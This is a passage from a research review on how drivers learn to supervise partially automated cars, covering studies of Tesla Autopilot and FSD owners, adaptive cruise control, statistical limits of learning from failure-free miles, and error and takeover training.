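A driver who learns by using the car predicts what it will do, watches what it does, and revises her idea of the car if she is surprised. Suppose she believes her adaptive cruise control slows for bends. When it holds its speed on the first tight exit ramp, she brakes, and from then on she expects to brake on ramps herself.

This can go wrong if she is thinking about something else and predicts nothing, or if she takes over too early to test her prediction. And when the car does surprise her, she learns that her prediction was wrong, but not why. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for example, a Tesla owner described chatting on a familiar road when the car ran over a large block of Styrofoam that it had not detected. The system might have trouble with pale objects, low objects or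 any object it has no category for, and the owner could not tell which from one collision.

Surprises can also raise trust without good reason. Another owner's car braked "out of nowhere" at a green light, and then a second car sped across the junction in front of it. The automation may have detected the second car, or it may have braked for nothing at a lucky moment. Tesla owners see unexplained braking often enough to call it phantom braking. An owner who believes the car saved her will probably trust it more at the next junction.

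### What happens to warnings that never come true

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology published an experiment on how a first description of adaptive cruise control affects what drivers later believe about it. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the results in more detail. Three groups of 17 people each read a different description. One was correct and included the situations the system could not handle, one left those situations out, and one added problems that never occurred. All 51 people then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

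After using the system, all three groups moved towards the beliefs of the correctly informed drivers. But trust grew steadily only among the correctly informed drivers and those who had read the false warnings, though the second group started lower. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell and did not recover. System failures did not reduce trust when drivers knew about them beforehand.

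The drivers also had a visual task to do at the wheel. The researchers used how much of it they did as a measure of attention, since a driver who expects trouble should pause the task. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did less only after they had met the problem once. This is one of the clearer signs that a written description can change behaviour, although it shows drivers preparing for trouble and not how well they braked.

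Drivers who had read the false warnings tended to forget them, and by the second drive they were paying less attention in the situations the warnings described. They were right to relax, because these problems did not exist, but drivers also forget real limits. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a car with adaptive cruise control along the same real-world route ten times in two months. Limits they had read about but did not encounter on the road tended to disappear from their mental models.

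A driver cannot tell a false warning in a manual from a true one about something rare, because in both cases nothing happens. The drivers in the road study drove one route of about 37 kilometres, so they had no chance to see most of what a manual warns about.

Drivers learned the rest quickly. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or 185 kilometres and 3.5 hours in total. Beggiato and colleagues found that all three followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice, whether from one drive to two or from five to ten, brings roughly the same proportional improvement. The researchers recommend reminding drivers of the system's limits occasionally, for instance on the car's display.

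### Six months with a new car

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 37 American drivers for about six months as they drove the first car they had owned with adaptive cruise control. The drivers took the same true-or-false test six times and rated their confidence in their answers. Eight questions covered what the system does and 15 covered its limits. The table leaves out the second of the six tests.

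| Week | Correct on functions | Correct on limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The drivers' confidence clearly rose, but their improvement on the questions about limits was small enough that it might be chance (p = 0.07). Nearly all of that improvement came in the first month. Over the next five months, the drivers grew steadily more confident even though their answers hardly improved. The levels of the confidence and accuracy scores can't be compared, because a driver with no confidence in any answer would still score 25 percent for confidence, and one who guessed would get about half the true-or-false questions right.

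Carney and colleagues sorted the 37 drivers by their final scores. Twelve had fairly weak knowledge and high confidence. Over the six months, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points, while their test scores had fallen by 3.6. Ten others ended with strong knowledge and high confidence, and their confidence had risen by almost as much, 19.2 points. The eight whose test scores rose most, by 25 points, became only 2.8 points more confident. Sorting people by final scores exaggerates such contrasts, but the pattern suggests that these drivers' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

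Twenty-seven of the owners then drove a simulator in which the cruise control reached several of its limits. Carney and colleagues compared them with two groups from an earlier study, in which the team had used screening and training to form one group with strong mental models and one with weak ones. The owners knew more than the weak group and less than the strong group. Because screening helped form the strong group, its lead over the owners does not measure the effect of training alone.

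When the vehicle ahead drifted towards the hard shoulder and the cruise control lost track of it, the owners responded about as fast as the strong group and faster than the weak one. But when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle that the cruise control did not detect, the strong group was faster than the owners. Perhaps the owners had seen their cars lose track of a vehicle at the edge of the lane but had never come up behind an undetected motorcycle. This is only a guess, and among the owners, test scores did not predict how soon they responded to either event.

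### Predicting the car and trusting it

A driver can get better at predicting an automated car without trusting it more. The beliefs of the drivers with the idealised description became more accurate while their trust fell. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust did not. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

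Tesla owners provide a useful comparison because many supervise two Level 2 systems in the same car. Autopilot is meant for motorways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, launched in October 2020, also drove on city streets. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 owners between February and June 2022, 82 percent of whom had both systems. In an email to prepare FSD Beta users, Tesla warned that the system might "do the wrong thing at the worst time", told them not to become complacent, and added that every driver must stay alert when using Autopilot.

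Forty-six owners mentioned looking away from the road or otherwise failing to monitor Autopilot. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Another would look away for a couple of minutes on a straight, clear road, and cited almost three years of experience with Autopilot as one reason this was safe. None of the 46 was talking about FSD Beta, which many owners found stressful because it made so many mistakes. One owner reported intervening 43 times on an 11-mile round trip.

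The same email covered both systems, so it does not explain why owners watched FSD Beta and not Autopilot. The most likely reason is that FSD Beta kept surprising them and Autopilot seldom did. But city streets demand more attention than motorways, and the owners had used Autopilot for 27 months on average, compared with eight for FSD Beta. They were volunteers from online Tesla communities, 91 percent of them men, and Tesla had chosen many of the FSD Beta users for their high safety scores. Ordinary buyers might have watched either system less closely.

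A later version of the system seems to have surprised its users less often. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people between March and July 2024 who had used FSD for at least six months. One said he usually knew what the car would do, but that at junctions he had driven through a hundred times, it would behave the same way 98 times and then suddenly do something else. If the car deviates at random in 2 percent of passes, a driver has a 67 percent chance of seeing no deviation in 20 passes. The interviewee had seen the car deviate, and said he never fully trusted it and stayed ready to take over.

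Other participants found that long experience made them less attentive. One said it was possible to "zone out" on a long drive and not remember driving, and another admitted briefly falling asleep on the highway. All these accounts rely on what drivers noticed and chose to report, so they can't show how often such lapses happen.

Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next), relied less on memory by recording her experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, she reported in her 2017 study that she had better situation awareness with the automation on, but also experienced distraction, difficulty handling unexpected failures, and mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about what the automation is doing. She was only one driver, but since she got confused about the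 car's mode despite being an expert on these problems, ordinary owners probably do too.

### What a clean record can prove

A driver learns little about rare failures from a thousand miles without one. Suppose a failure happens at random, on average once per 10,000 miles. The chance of driving m miles without meeting it is e<sup>−m/10,000</sup>, which is about 90 percent for 1,000 miles, so about nine in ten drivers with that much experience will never have seen the failure.

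The driver has to estimate the true rate from her own record. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the statistical "rule of three" puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate at about 3/n.

The rule gives the highest failure rate at which such a clean record is still plausible, meaning that it has at least a 5 percent chance of occurring. If the failure has probability p in each mile, the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

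| Miles driven | Chance of never having met a failure that occurs once per 10,000 miles | Highest failure rate a clean record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | one per 333 miles |
| 5,000 | 61% | one per 1,667 miles |
| 10,000 | 37% | one per 3,333 miles |
| 30,000 | 5% | one per 10,000 miles |

After 1,000 miles without a failure, a driver still cannot rule out a rate of one failure every 333 miles. She needs 30,000 miles without a failure to show that the rate is no worse than one every 10,000 miles. That would take about three years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with the automation on.

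Even this assumes that all miles are alike. Suppose the failure happens only when the sun is low, and she does 2 percent of her driving then. Only 20 of her 1,000 miles are evidence about it, and the bound for driving in low sun is 3/20, or about one failure every seven miles.

Driving without failures is also weak evidence that a system is good rather than much worse. Suppose one car fails on average once per 10,000 miles and another once per 100,000. After 1,000 miles, 90.5 percent of drivers of the first car and 99 percent of drivers of the second will have had no failure. A driver who initially thought she was equally likely to have either car, and has had no failure, should now raise the chance that she has the safer one from 50 percent to 0.990 / (0.990 + 0.905), or 52 percent.

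Few people are likely to reason this way. The driver has hundreds of trips without trouble, and each one feels like further proof. She has correctly learned that failures are uncommon, but she is wrong to treat this as evidence that they are rare enough for her to look away.

Her experience may also make the car seem more reliable than it is. If she takes over whenever the car seems likely to fail, she won't see the failures that would sometimes have followed. If she is reading her email, she may miss small errors that the car corrects on its own.

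### Owners who test the limits

Some owners deliberately look for the system's limits. In the study by Nordhoff and colleagues, 48 of the 103 owners described using Autopilot in places it was not designed for, such as city streets, roundabouts or unmarked roads. One had not realised at first that Autopilot was meant for highways. Others trusted it too much, had seen it work on such roads before, or wanted to find out what it could do. The figure of 48 covers all these reasons, so it does not show how many owners were testing the car on purpose. Nine people also said they chose different routes with FSD Beta, partly to help develop it.

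Testing a car on purpose differs from overtrusting it. An owner who tries Autopilot on a roundabout to see whether it can handle it expects that it might fail, and is probably watching closely. She may be safer then than an owner who has stopped thinking about roundabouts. But she has to wait to see what the car does, which leaves her less time to brake if it fails.

She also learns less from the test than she may think. Even if the car gets round the roundabout safely five times out of five, it could still fail on almost half of its attempts. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. An owner who concludes that Autopilot "can do roundabouts" is trusting five trials over a correct warning in the manual.

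Companies that test automated vehicles take some precautions, such as choosing and coaching the driver. An owner testing a car has no coach or agreed procedure, and often no one else in the car to notice a mistake. Other road users, such as a cyclist on a roundabout, don't know that a test is going on.

### When an update changes the car

Owners, like the Chinese safety drivers, may have to relearn their car after a software update. One FSD user interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues said that after each update he had to rebuild his trust by finding out again what the car could and could not do. Others also needed time to adjust, although some problems had improved. One driver found phantom braking "less frequent" in newer versions. The researchers stopped recruiting after 17 interviews, partly because new software might have meant that participants were describing systems that behaved differently.

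Under the rule of three, an update can set n back to zero. An owner who has driven 20,000 miles without a failure can put the failure rate at no more than about one in 6,700 miles. If an update changed the function she relies on, and she has driven 200 miles without a failure since, the bound rises to one in 67. Her old miles still count if the update left that function unchanged, but she usually can't tell whether it did.

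Tests of Tesla's Model 3 suggest that this is a practical concern. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* reports that results varied between cars and between runs of the same car, and warns that wireless updates may introduce hidden faults that later affect safety. This variation also makes it harder to learn from other owners. Many of the 17 FSD users relied on YouTube videos and posts by other owners, and one said these helped him know what to look out for. But a video may show a different software version, and even a car with the same version may behave differently.

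An update can also change how the car monitors its driver. In September 2016, Edmunds' *A Less Automatic Autopilot* reported that the latest version of Autopilot would shut down unless drivers took hold of the wheel from time to time. An owner who had learned to drive without touching the wheel had to unlearn the habit.

Tesla has widened access to its software without requiring owners to train. It first gave FSD Beta to selected owners, and about 160,000 had it by the time Nordhoff and colleagues published their study. By 2024, as one participant in the later study pointed out, anyone with a suitable car could subscribe for $99 a month. The same participant said the software came with no instruction booklet, and several others said they had received no systematic introduction to it.

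An update that halves the rate of a failure also gives owners half as many chances to learn about it. An owner who remembers a fault that no longer exists loses little by being careful. Owners who started with the newer version are in more danger, because they may never have seen a fault that still occurs on rare occasions.

### Is the road a good place to learn?

Experience teaches some things that classroom training doesn't. A driver who meets a failure on the road sees it from her own seat, at full speed and in real traffic, so she learns the cues she will need next time. Some of the FSD users had learned to recognise early signs of trouble, such as certain lane markings or junction layouts. One said taking over was less frightening after he had done it a few times. Carney and colleagues cite a study by Novakazi and colleagues (2020) that combined driving data from 132 people with 12 interviews.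 The study found that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them form a better mental model.

The lessons also seem to last, at least for a few weeks. In Beggiato's simulator study, drivers who had encountered a problem not mentioned in their description of the system were more careful in the same situation on later drives, while the effect of warnings about problems they never encountered faded. The Chinese safety drivers described a similar effect from their own near misses.

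But drivers learn from a failure only after they first encounter it, and that first time is when they are least prepared. This is acceptable if the failure is a clumsy lane change on an empty road, but not if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, who would suffer most of the harm. Learning on the road therefore works best for frequent, mild failures and worst for rare, severe ones, which most drivers will not encounter in their first thousand miles.

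Drivers can also lose some of their manual skill after long use of automation. Nineteen of the owners interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues reported feeling less skilled, less comfortable or less in control when they drove without it. A supervisor whose manual driving has worsened is less able to take over, even if she can predict the car better than before. One of the FSD users switched the system off now and then to stay in practice.

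Beggiato's thesis concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not enough. He was concerned with stable trust and acceptance, not crashes, but his attention results support the same conclusion, because drivers with a correct description did not need to experience a failure to learn where to be careful. A description gives a driver some protection the first time she meets a limit, and experience then shows her what the limit looks like. Neither helps much with a limit she read about a year ago and has never met, unless something reminds her of it.

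The risk to other road users depends on how often failures happen across all the cars. Suppose that 160,000 drivers each cover 1,000 miles with a system that has a dangerous failure once per 10,000 miles. Together they will experience about 16,000 failures, but about 145,000 of them will not experience any.

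## Can emergencies be rehearsed before the job?

Trainers can stage a rare failure before a supervisor faces it on the road. Error training takes this approach, letting learners encounter failures, make mistakes safely and find out how to correct them. If practice and recognition matter as much as the theories of skill suggest, trainees should learn more from this than from a manual.

Experiments suggest that rehearsing emergencies helps with the first takeover after a course. But they mostly tested students and other ordinary drivers soon after the training, with events much like the ones they had practised.

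### Mistakes, mentoring and mastery

In *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi and Roberts (2020) built an error-training course for drivers using Level 2 systems. They followed the "3M" method, which other researchers had used to teach drivers of ordinary cars to anticipate hazards.

The course ran in PowerPoint. For each scene, the trainee saw seven snapshots of the road from the driver's seat, each for two seconds. If she thought she should take over, she clicked a button to switch the automation off. In a scene with roadworks ahead, the three stages would go like this:

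1. **Mistake.** The trainee leaves the automation on as the car approaches the roadworks.
2. **Mentoring.** The program tells her that she should have taken over, explains that the system may not detect stationary objects, and lets her try again.
3. **Mastery.** She practises once more, in a more complex situation, to show that she has learned the skill.

Seven of the 14 scenes called for a takeover, with hazards such as a sharp curve, worn lane markings, a crossing cyclist or an oversized truck. The other seven did not, so trainees could not succeed by taking over every time. A trainee who took over correctly also had to say why, and the program corrected her if her reason was wrong.

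Ebadi and Roberts tested the course on 36 drivers with an average age of about 22. One group took the course. Another read the parts of an owner's manual on the system's limits, knowing that a quiz would follow. A placebo group learned about unrelated features, such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove through ten simulated scenes, seven of which required a takeover.

The course group took over successfully 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the manual group and 24 percent for the placebo group. According to Ebadi and Roberts, the course did not make drivers oversensitive in the three scenes without a hazard.

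That difference is far larger than the studies of manuals and videos found. In the AAA experiments, drivers made the right decision about 70 percent of the time whatever their training. Part of the difference may come from how decisions were scored. The 3M trainees had practised switching the automation off near roadworks and behind an oversized truck, and the simulator test included scenes that fit the same descriptions, so they had learned that the researchers wanted a takeover there. A driver who had read the manual might have decided to leave the automation on and watch closely, which the researchers would have scored as a failure.

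The test also contained some less familiar scenes, such as a car pulling out of a driveway and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The 3M group did best in every scene, so its members had probably done more than memorise answers. But Ebadi and Roberts scored each takeover only as successful or not, and reported no reaction times or crashes. Their results show that trainees recognised where to take over, but provide less evidence of how they would cope if they recognised the danger late.

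*Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the same three groups and the same number of drivers as the 2020 study, and adds that the course improved trust in the automation. It appears to be the journal version of that study, so the two publications should count as one result from about a dozen trained drivers.

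### A course built around one bus route

The Federal Transit Administration's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* (2023) describes a pilot in which researchers at a US government transport centre adapted the method for the safety drivers of automated buses. Connecticut was planning to test three Level 4 buses on a busway just under 10 miles long and closed to other vehicles. The researchers rode the route with a camera while local staff pointed out trouble spots. They chose four for the course: a junction where a wall hides cross traffic, a crossing behind a concrete pillar, a dark underpass, and a station where people run across the busway.

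Trainees did three exercises for each spot. First, they clicked on the place in a picture where a hazard might emerge. Next, they chose whether to prepare to steer, prepare to control the speed or keep watching. Finally, they switched between a video of the road and a picture in which they had to find red cars. They failed this exercise if they looked at the cars for more than two seconds at a time, or at all when the bus was near the hazard. After a mistake, the program explained the right answer and let them try again.

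No bus operators were available, so the researchers tested 14 federal employees. Correct answers rose from 41.7 to 94 percent among the seven who took the course. The other seven learned about the features of a Cadillac instead, and their score rose only from 48.8 to 50 percent. The trained group gained 89 percentage points in the attention exercise, 39 in finding the hazard and 29 in choosing an action.

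These gains are hard to interpret because the final test used the same four spots as the course. The course had also taught the two-second rule, while the comparison group had no feedback to infer it from. Controlling the speed was always a correct action on this bus, because pressing the brake switched the automation off, so a trainee could pass that part of the test by giving the same answer four times. Nobody in the pilot had to prevent a crash. The researchers assumed that the bus would stop safely by itself, so takeovers would mainly save time.

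The method has a practical advantage for companies that test vehicles on fixed routes, because a trainer with a camera and ordinary office software can let new staff practise on the junctions where they will work. This applies the old principle that people transfer more of their training to the job when the two have elements in common. The attention exercise also addresses the kind of long glance away from the road that preceded the Tempe crash. But a trainee who keeps her glances short for a minute while a program scores them may still look away for longer on an uneventful shift.

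### Practising the takeover itself

Level 3 cars signal the driver to take over, so most courses for them have focused on how quickly and smoothly people respond. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi, 2020) compared three versions of a one-hour introduction. One group watched videos of takeovers. Two groups practised takeovers in a virtual reality (VR) headset, one using a game controller and the other using a steering wheel and pedals. A control group had no introduction. Each group had 21 people.

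All 84 participants then watched a nature series while a simulated car drove itself. When a vehicle blocked the lane ahead, the car gave them ten seconds to take over.

| Preparation | Average time, first critical takeover | Standard deviation | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 s | 2.23 s | 31.7% |
| Video | 3.72 s | 1.35 s | 46.1% |
| VR with game controller | 2.94 s | 0.53 s | 63.0% |
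| VR with wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 0.95 s | 65.8% |

Practice reduced both the average takeover time and the spread. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, about 21 percent of unprepared drivers would need more than six seconds, compared with less than 1 percent of those who practised with a wheel and pedals. That group was also the only one to hold the lane more steadily after its first takeover. However, its training caused more discomfort, with 38 percent of the group reporting moderate or severe dizziness and 43 percent reporting disorientation.

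The differences in takeover time disappeared at the second takeover, when drivers with no preparation responded about as fast as those who had prepared for an hour. In 2017, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues had compared drivers who had read about takeover requests, experienced them, done both or done neither, and they also found that preparation helped more at the first takeover than at the next. Ebnali and colleagues report that a description helped more than practice at the first takeover in that study, whereas their own experiment suggests the reverse. The two studies used different descriptions, so a good explanation may help more than a poor rehearsal.

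Preparation still matters even though one takeover teaches the same lesson, because the first critical takeover on the road may decide whether the driver crashes. The finding therefore supports making sure that everyone has had that first takeover somewhere safe.

In a 2016 simulator study, William Payre and colleagues gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car. Among drivers with simple practice, those who trusted the car more took longer to respond in an emergency. The researchers found no such relationship among drivers with elaborate practice. This suggests that elaborate practice can also keep trust from slowing drivers down, though the lack of a correlation in a group of about 35 is weak evidence.

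Few researchers have checked whether practice carries over to real traffic. Sportillo (2019), in *Get Ready for Automated Driving with Mixed Reality*, designed a portable course for Level 3 cars and tested it in simulators and on public roads. In the road test, a hidden person controlled a car that appeared to drive itself. Sportillo and two colleagues reported this test separately in 2019. The 60 inexperienced participants trained with a video, VR or augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real car. Training with VR or augmented reality seemed to improve reaction times to takeover requests. This is some of the best evidence that such skills carry over from a headset to the road, but the researchers could issue only requests that were safe in traffic, so they could not test a real emergency.

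### When extra practice adds little speed

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of practice and instruction. They divided 48 new drivers in China into three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only the basics of using the system. The second group also discussed crashes and learned about the limits of Level 3 cars, the effects of distraction, and a driver's legal responsibility. The third group received all of this instruction and also rehearsed a takeover four times in a simulator, with feedback on speed and accuracy each time.

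Drivers practised taking over in a fixed order. They put their other task aside and scanned the road, then took control by braking, steering or pressing a button, and then watched the traffic and chose a manoeuvre. In the test, they were busy with sums or a memory task when the car signalled them to take over, 6 or 10 seconds before it reached a construction zone or dense fog.

Both trained groups took control about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group. A car at 45 mph travels about 16 metres in that time. But the drivers who had practised were no faster than those who had received only the instruction.

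One reason may be that everyone, including the baseline group, had already experienced a takeover request in a warm-up drive. In the study by Ebnali and colleagues, unprepared drivers caught up after one such event, so the drivers in Wang's study may have gained most of the benefit of practice before the comparison began. The 0.8 seconds would then have come from the lessons on limits and responsibility. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers took over sooner after training about their responsibilities than after training about the system's limits.

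However, drivers who had rehearsed found the takeovers less demanding than the other two groups did. Before the request came, they spent more time looking at the mirrors and roadside and completed fewer of the sums. They also kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group. Wang and colleagues conclude that they kept closer to the centre than the instruction-only group too, but that difference was not significant in their own analysis.

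The change in scanning could matter most for silent failures, because a driver who checks the road more often has a better chance of noticing one. But practice widened the area drivers scanned only when they could pause the other task at will, not when they had to work at the task's pace. A safety driver who has to answer an engineer's questions while the car drives may be closer to the second situation. Wang and colleagues did not test silent failures, so their study does not show whether wider scanning helps drivers notice them.

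Courses in real cars have so far produced less evidence about performance. Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving, trained more than 150 members of the public at five sites between September 2024 and March 2025. *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues, 2025) describes a curriculum of theory, closed-track exercises and drives on public roads, with a simulator version at one German site. Participants answered questions about their knowledge of the systems, their attitudes and their willingness to use the systems. Their answers can show whether they understood and liked the course, but not whether they would brake sooner.

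### How closely did the tests resemble the practice?

A supervisor will rarely meet exactly the failure she rehearsed. Most of these experiments give little evidence of how she would handle a different one, because the researchers tested participants on what they had taught them.

| Study | What trainees practised | What the test contained | Warning in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebadi and Roberts | Switching off in seven kinds of scene | Mostly the same kinds of scene; two with identical descriptions | None described |
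| Federal Transit Administration | Four spots on one bus route | The same four spots, on a laptop | No driving |
| Ebnali and colleagues | Takeovers in VR or on video | The same types of takeover in a simulator | 10 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues | Four takeovers in a simulator | Roadworks and fog in the same simulator | 6 or 10 seconds |
| Sportillo | Takeovers in VR or augmented reality | Takeover requests on public roads | Yes |

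Another problem is that trainees expect emergencies. In the test by Ebadi and Roberts, seven out of ten scenes called for a takeover. Trainees who have just spent an hour looking for trouble, and then find it in most scenes, have no time to grow complacent, whereas a safety driver may go through thousands of junctions between serious failures.

In a more demanding test, published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots to deal with control problems in an unfamiliar aircraft model. Ten practised the failures in a predictable order, with each failure always taking the same form. The other ten practised the same failures in varied situations, without knowing which would come next. All 20 then had to apply what they had learned to a surprise in the simulator.

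The pilots with unpredictable training understood and handled the surprise better. The training helped them use what they knew when they were not expecting to need it. It does not seem to have made them better at flying the aircraft in general, because the two groups performed about equally in control tests without the surprise. Working Boeing 747 pilots also had trouble using what they knew when they met familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms.

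During training, the pilots given unpredictable scenarios took longer to identify the failures than those given predictable ones, who already knew part of the answer. A company that judges its course by how well recruits do on the last day would therefore probably choose predictable drills.

For a safety driver, a varied course might replace the foam block with a cyclist-shaped dummy on one run and a stalled car behind a bend on the next, followed by several runs in which nothing goes wrong. The coach would not tell the driver what to expect on each run. This is an inference from one small study of pilots, who had more time to think than a driver does. No comparable study has tested the principle with people supervising cars.

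### Do staged failures make people check more?

Practice in taking over helps only if the supervisor notices that she has to. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency, but Manzey had helped to test a different kind of practice, in which trainees experience failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it fail during their training.

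People who had seen the aid fail were less complacent afterwards. They checked its later advice more thoroughly before acting on it, though they still did not check everything they should have. This is some of the clearer evidence that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than hearing about one.

The task differed from supervising a car because participants could look up information to check each diagnosis, and complacency meant looking up too little. A driver has no such information to consult and has to keep watching the road through hours when she doesn't need to act. Seeing the automation fail during training might make her watch more closely in her first weeks, but the experiment did not follow people long enough to show when that effect wears off.

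Making mistakes in training can also make people less confident in their ability. In 2000, Karolina Ivancic and Beryl Hesketh compared learners who made errors in a driving simulator with learners whose training let them avoid errors. Those who had made errors drove better in later tests and were less confident in their driving skill. That combination is close to ideal for a supervisor, who needs to be good at taking over but shouldn't rely on that skill. Emergency training for ordinary drivers has sometimes had the opposite effect.

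### The warning from skid training

Several Nordic countries have required new drivers to practise on slippery surfaces. Skids are dangerous and rare, so the idea, much as with takeover training, was that drivers should first experience them in a safe place. In Norway, Alf Glad found in 1988 that crash risk had risen among young men after such training became compulsory. In Finland, Katila, Keskinen and Hatakka (1996) found that compulsory skid training had not reduced new drivers' crashes on slippery roads.

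The usual explanation is overconfidence. A driver who learned to control a skid on a practice track may drive faster on ice, or go out in weather she would otherwise have avoided. The extra risk can cancel out the extra skill. Her skill may also fade over a winter or two while she still believes she can handle a skid. Katila and colleagues saw a conflict between two aims of these courses, teaching drivers to avoid skids and teaching them to recover from one. Practicing controlled slides may make drivers better at recovering from skids but less likely to avoid them.

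Nils Petter Gregersen, a Swedish traffic researcher, tested this explanation in 1996. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups. One group practised braking and avoiding an obstacle until they were as good at it as possible. The other did exercises meant to show them that their ability in such situations was limited and unpredictable. When tested a week later, the groups performed equally well, but the drivers who had trained for skill rated themselves more highly.

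Supporters of this "insight" approach can therefore answer the skid studies by arguing that emergency practice need not make drivers reckless if it aims to show them how easily they can fail. However, Gregersen measured confidence and skill, not crashes, so his experiment cannot show that insight training makes drivers safer.

Takeover training could create the same danger. A safety driver who feels sure she can rescue the car at the last moment usually cannot make the automation drive faster, but she can wait longer before stepping in. If training makes her respond 0.8 seconds sooner and she then waits 0.8 seconds longer to see whether the car handles the situation, she is no better off. She would be more likely to wait if her company asked drivers to hold back so that engineers could study a fault.

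An insight exercise for supervisors could use that mistake. A coach could tell the trainee to react only after the car should have started braking. In the earlier 45 mph example, the slower driver would then hit the obstacle at about 29 mph. On a track, the obstacle would be foam. The trainee would experience why she has to act before she can be certain, which is harder to learn from a lecture or a series of successful saves.

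Studies of takeover practice have not settled whether it makes supervisors overconfident. Hergeth's drivers trusted the automation less after becoming familiar with takeover requests. Wang and colleagues found no difference in trust between their groups, while Roberts and colleagues found that trust improved, which they treat as a benefit. In the VR study, drivers who had practised began with more trust than unprepared drivers, who later caught up. But trust in the car is different from confidence in one's own ability to save it, and skid training suggests that practice can raise that confidence too far.

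### Months later, with nobody watching

The transit researchers chose error training partly because earlier randomised trials had shown, in their words, that it can "reduce crashes". Those trials trained new drivers of ordinary cars to anticipate hazards. The larger one, published by Thomas and colleagues in 2016, followed more than 5,000 young drivers in California and found no overall reduction in crashes. Young men who took the course had about 24 percent fewer crashes than young men who did not, but young women showed no benefit. This result is still more encouraging than those of the skid studies, perhaps because the course taught drivers where to look for danger rather than how to escape it. However, the trial does not show that error training would prevent crashes among people who supervise automation.

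A trial with supervisors would need to be about as large. If 5 percent of supervisors had a crash in a year and a course reduced this to 4 percent, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing companies do not employ nearly enough safety drivers for that, but carmakers sell enough vehicles to run such a trial with owners.

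Researchers can more easily study how long practised skills last, but the takeover experiments tested people on the day they trained or shortly afterwards. Research on other skills suggests that the timing of the test matters. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. Performance hardly changed within a day of training, but after more than a year it had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. That loss would put the average person below roughly nine in ten of those tested straight after training.

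Arthur and colleagues found that skill fades less in physical tasks and tasks that depend on speed than in mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy. A supervisor's braking should therefore hold up well, especially as she uses the pedal every day, but her ability to recognise an unusual failure is more likely to decline. Refresher training would be more useful if it presented a few new and unpredictable failures instead of repeating the braking drill.

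Professional supervisors may also respond differently from the students and new drivers in most of these studies. Experienced drivers already scan the road well, so they might gain less from learning where hazards appear. They might gain more from seeing how automation fails, because years of driving a taxi or bus have not taught them that. Either way, a test on recruits would have to measure something other than their final exam performance.

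A company could test rehearsal without waiting for crashes by giving half of its recruits the usual track drills and the other half varied failures mixed with uneventful runs. Six months later, it could bring everyone back for what looks like a routine simulator session. After half an hour of faultless driving, the car would suddenly fail to brake for a hazard that neither group had practised. How soon each driver started to brake would show whether the rehearsal had lasted, and an eye recording would show whether she had been looking at the road.

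## What changes when the supervisor is remote?

The supervisors discussed so far mostly sat in the vehicle or in a simulator. A remote operator works from a control room, sometimes on another continent, and knows only what reaches her over the data link. What she has to learn depends on her role. A remote driver, who steers and brakes herself, has to relearn familiar driving skills through a screen. An operator who gives remote assistance advises the car rather than driving it, but she has to judge a scene she has only just seen.

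### What the operator loses

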